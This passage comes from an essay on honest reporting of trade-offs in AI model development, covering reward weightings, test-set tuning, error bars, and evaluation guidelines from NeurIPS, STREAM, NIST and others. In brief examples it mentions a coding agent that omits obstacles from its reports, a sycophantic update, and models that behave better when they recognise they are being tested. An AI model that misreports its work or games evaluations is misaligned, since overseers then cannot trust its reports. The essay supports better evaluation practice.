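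Choosing after seeing the results isn't dishonest as long as the developer says so and gives the reason. Chen and colleagues give a reason. They recommend one weighting to people who want accurate answers that stick to the question, and another to people who want more detail and don't mind some related information. This nearly meets the test, since readers with different priorities can see which model to use. They don't say in the paper whether they had a rule before they saw the scores.

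People inside a company may also disagree about whether a trade-off is acceptable, as when OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic update. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. It would be useful to do the same in any report on several objectives, because a dissenting tester may have noticed something that no score measures.

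### Reporting what got worse

Suppose a new version of a coding agent takes fewer improper actions in tests than the old one, but more often fails to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. An honest announcement would report this regression alongside the improvement.

A customer who checks every step of an agent's work may still prefer the new version, while one who reads only the final summary may care more about the omissions. If the announcement gives both results, each customer knows what to test. If the developer reduced the omissions by adding instructions to one product, it should say so, because customers who use the model elsewhere won't get those instructions.

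Readers also need to know whether a model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, because it may then behave better than in real use. The International Network asks evaluators to report such signs alongside the results when they are explicit in the text the model generates.

Developers have no number to report for an objective they didn't measure, but they can at least name it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. Reliability here includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it copes with a rephrased request. Readers who saw only the accuracy scores would have no reason to suspect that reliability had lagged.

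### One headline rewritten

In the abstract of the factuality paper, Chen and colleagues report that their model reduced the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and gave 23% more detail, with no loss of overall helpfulness. These figures are correct, but readers of the abstract don't learn that there were other weightings. A version that passes the test could read:

> The main model was chosen from five reward weightings by their scores on the six benchmarks reported here. It makes 23% more supported claims than the starting model, and its share of unsupported claims is lower, at 31.9% compared with 55.0%. It wins 54.4% of comparisons with the starting model, with a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions. The other four weightings lowered the share of unsupported claims by 22 to 30 points and raised the number of supported claims by 28% to 88%, but won only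 37% to 52% of comparisons.

A reader who wants as much detail as possible now knows that another weighting in the table offers far more of it, probably at some cost in helpfulness. The new version also gives the level of unsupported claims alongside the change, so readers can see that nearly a third of the model's claims still lack support after the drop of 23.1 points.

Almost everything in the rewritten version is already in the paper. Chen and colleagues report the results of all five weightings, including the three that made the model less helpful, and disclose that training and evaluation share a claim checker. The rewritten version adds only a standard error, from a short calculation using the number of questions, and the inference that benchmark scores decided the choice of weights, which only the researchers could confirm.

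The rewritten headline still leaves out variation between training runs. One run per weighting isn't enough to calculate that variation, so the paper would have to state that the error bar doesn't include it.

### What existing norms ask for

Several checklists and guidelines cover parts of this, though none was written for reward weights. The checklist in *Show Your Work* is the most specific on tuning. It includes the range of each setting, the number of tries, the method of choosing values and the score used to select among them. Dodge and colleagues based it on a checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required with every paper submitted in 2019.

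In recent versions of the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether they specify their settings and how they chose them, whether they report error bars, and whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. They can answer no and explain why. But a paper can satisfy the checklist without giving scores for any of the settings they rejected.

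The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. These evaluators often adjust the instructions and other settings to get the best performance from a finished model, which raises the same problem as choosing weights. The network tells them to tune on one part of the questions and report results on another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reason for their final choice.

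Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the most practical advice on error bars. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score and comparing two models question by question. When questions come in related groups, such as several about the same text, the standard error should account for the grouping, because ten questions about one text carry less information than ten about different texts.

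Official guidance is moving in the same direction. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a set of draft guidelines for benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as voluntary and lists analyzing and reporting results as one of their three parts. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, NIST covers statistical uncertainty, suggests considering results for individual questions as well as averages, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses 22 language models and three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate uncertainty more efficiently.

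These documents cover only the uncertainty from testing one finished model. The Princeton comment lists two sources of variation in the NIST draft: the random sampling of the model's responses and the choice of test questions. STREAM calls for reporting the number of evaluation runs, which means the number of times the same model was tested. This is enough for a customer who will use that model, but not for a claim that one set of reward weights is better than another, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

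Trade-offs between objectives get the least attention. STREAM comes closest to requiring developers to report the settings they rejected. Developers must report results under important alternative conditions, such as different safeguards, or state that they didn't test any. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage developers from showing only favorable results. Developers must also say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered this in advance. But STREAM covers a model's capability in one dangerous field, so it has no item on what the developer gave up to achieve that capability.

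In its advice on what to measure, the International Network mentions that a company screening job applicants may care more about finding every strong candidate or about filtering out weak ones, depending on its aims. A developer could follow all of these documents and still not publish the table that would let such a company choose between models.

### Secrets, long tables and reviewers

A company that regards its reward weights as trade secrets has a reason to withhold the formula, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results. It can label its settings A to E and publish the precision, detail and win rate of each, which is enough for customers to see what it gave up. A researcher who proposes a new reward has to publish the formula too, because otherwise nobody can use or check it.

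STREAM deals with a harder version of this problem, since some details of the tests it covers could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including that party's statement in the report. An auditor could similarly confirm how many weightings a company tried and which data it used to choose between them.

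Some companies may withhold the table of alternatives for a less respectable reason, which is that it would show they chose a more popular model over a more truthful one. Customers would benefit most from seeing the table when a company has made that choice.

Another objection is that nobody reads long tables. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft for a future standard, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) describe a real trade-off, since more informative documentation can be harder to understand and maintain. But a developer doesn't have to put everything in one place. The headline can give the range of results, as in the rewritten abstract, a short table can show the Pareto-optimal settings and the number of settings tried, and a data file can hold the rest.

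A table can also be useful when very few people read it, because one careful reader is enough to find a mistake. One of ENCORE's results appears to contain a mistake, which readers can see only because ENCORE reports the score for each task.

The objection about reviewers is more serious. Tuning on the test set breaks a textbook rule, and some researchers regard it as fraud. An author who admits to it therefore risks rejection, and could probably avoid that risk by saying nothing. Silence also hurts researchers who tune only on validation data, because their models are compared with published scores that test-set tuning has raised, and they can't tell which scores those are.

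Fregonara and colleagues call on researchers to disclose when they have tuned on the test set, so that later researchers can compare test-tuned models with each other. In their experiments, such comparisons hardly changed the rankings. They stress that they don't want to normalize test-set tuning. Their argument is weaker for trade-offs, where the size of each gain and loss matters as well as the ranking. An author who discloses test-set tuning should therefore also estimate how much selecting on the test set inflated the results.

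Reviewers don't always punish openness. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the factuality paper, which has a full table of weightings and no separate validation data. But Chen and colleagues never state outright that they chose the weights on the benchmarks, which authors might be afraid to admit. Reviewers could make that admission safer by asking for a fresh test set or a correction to the scores before they consider rejecting the paper.
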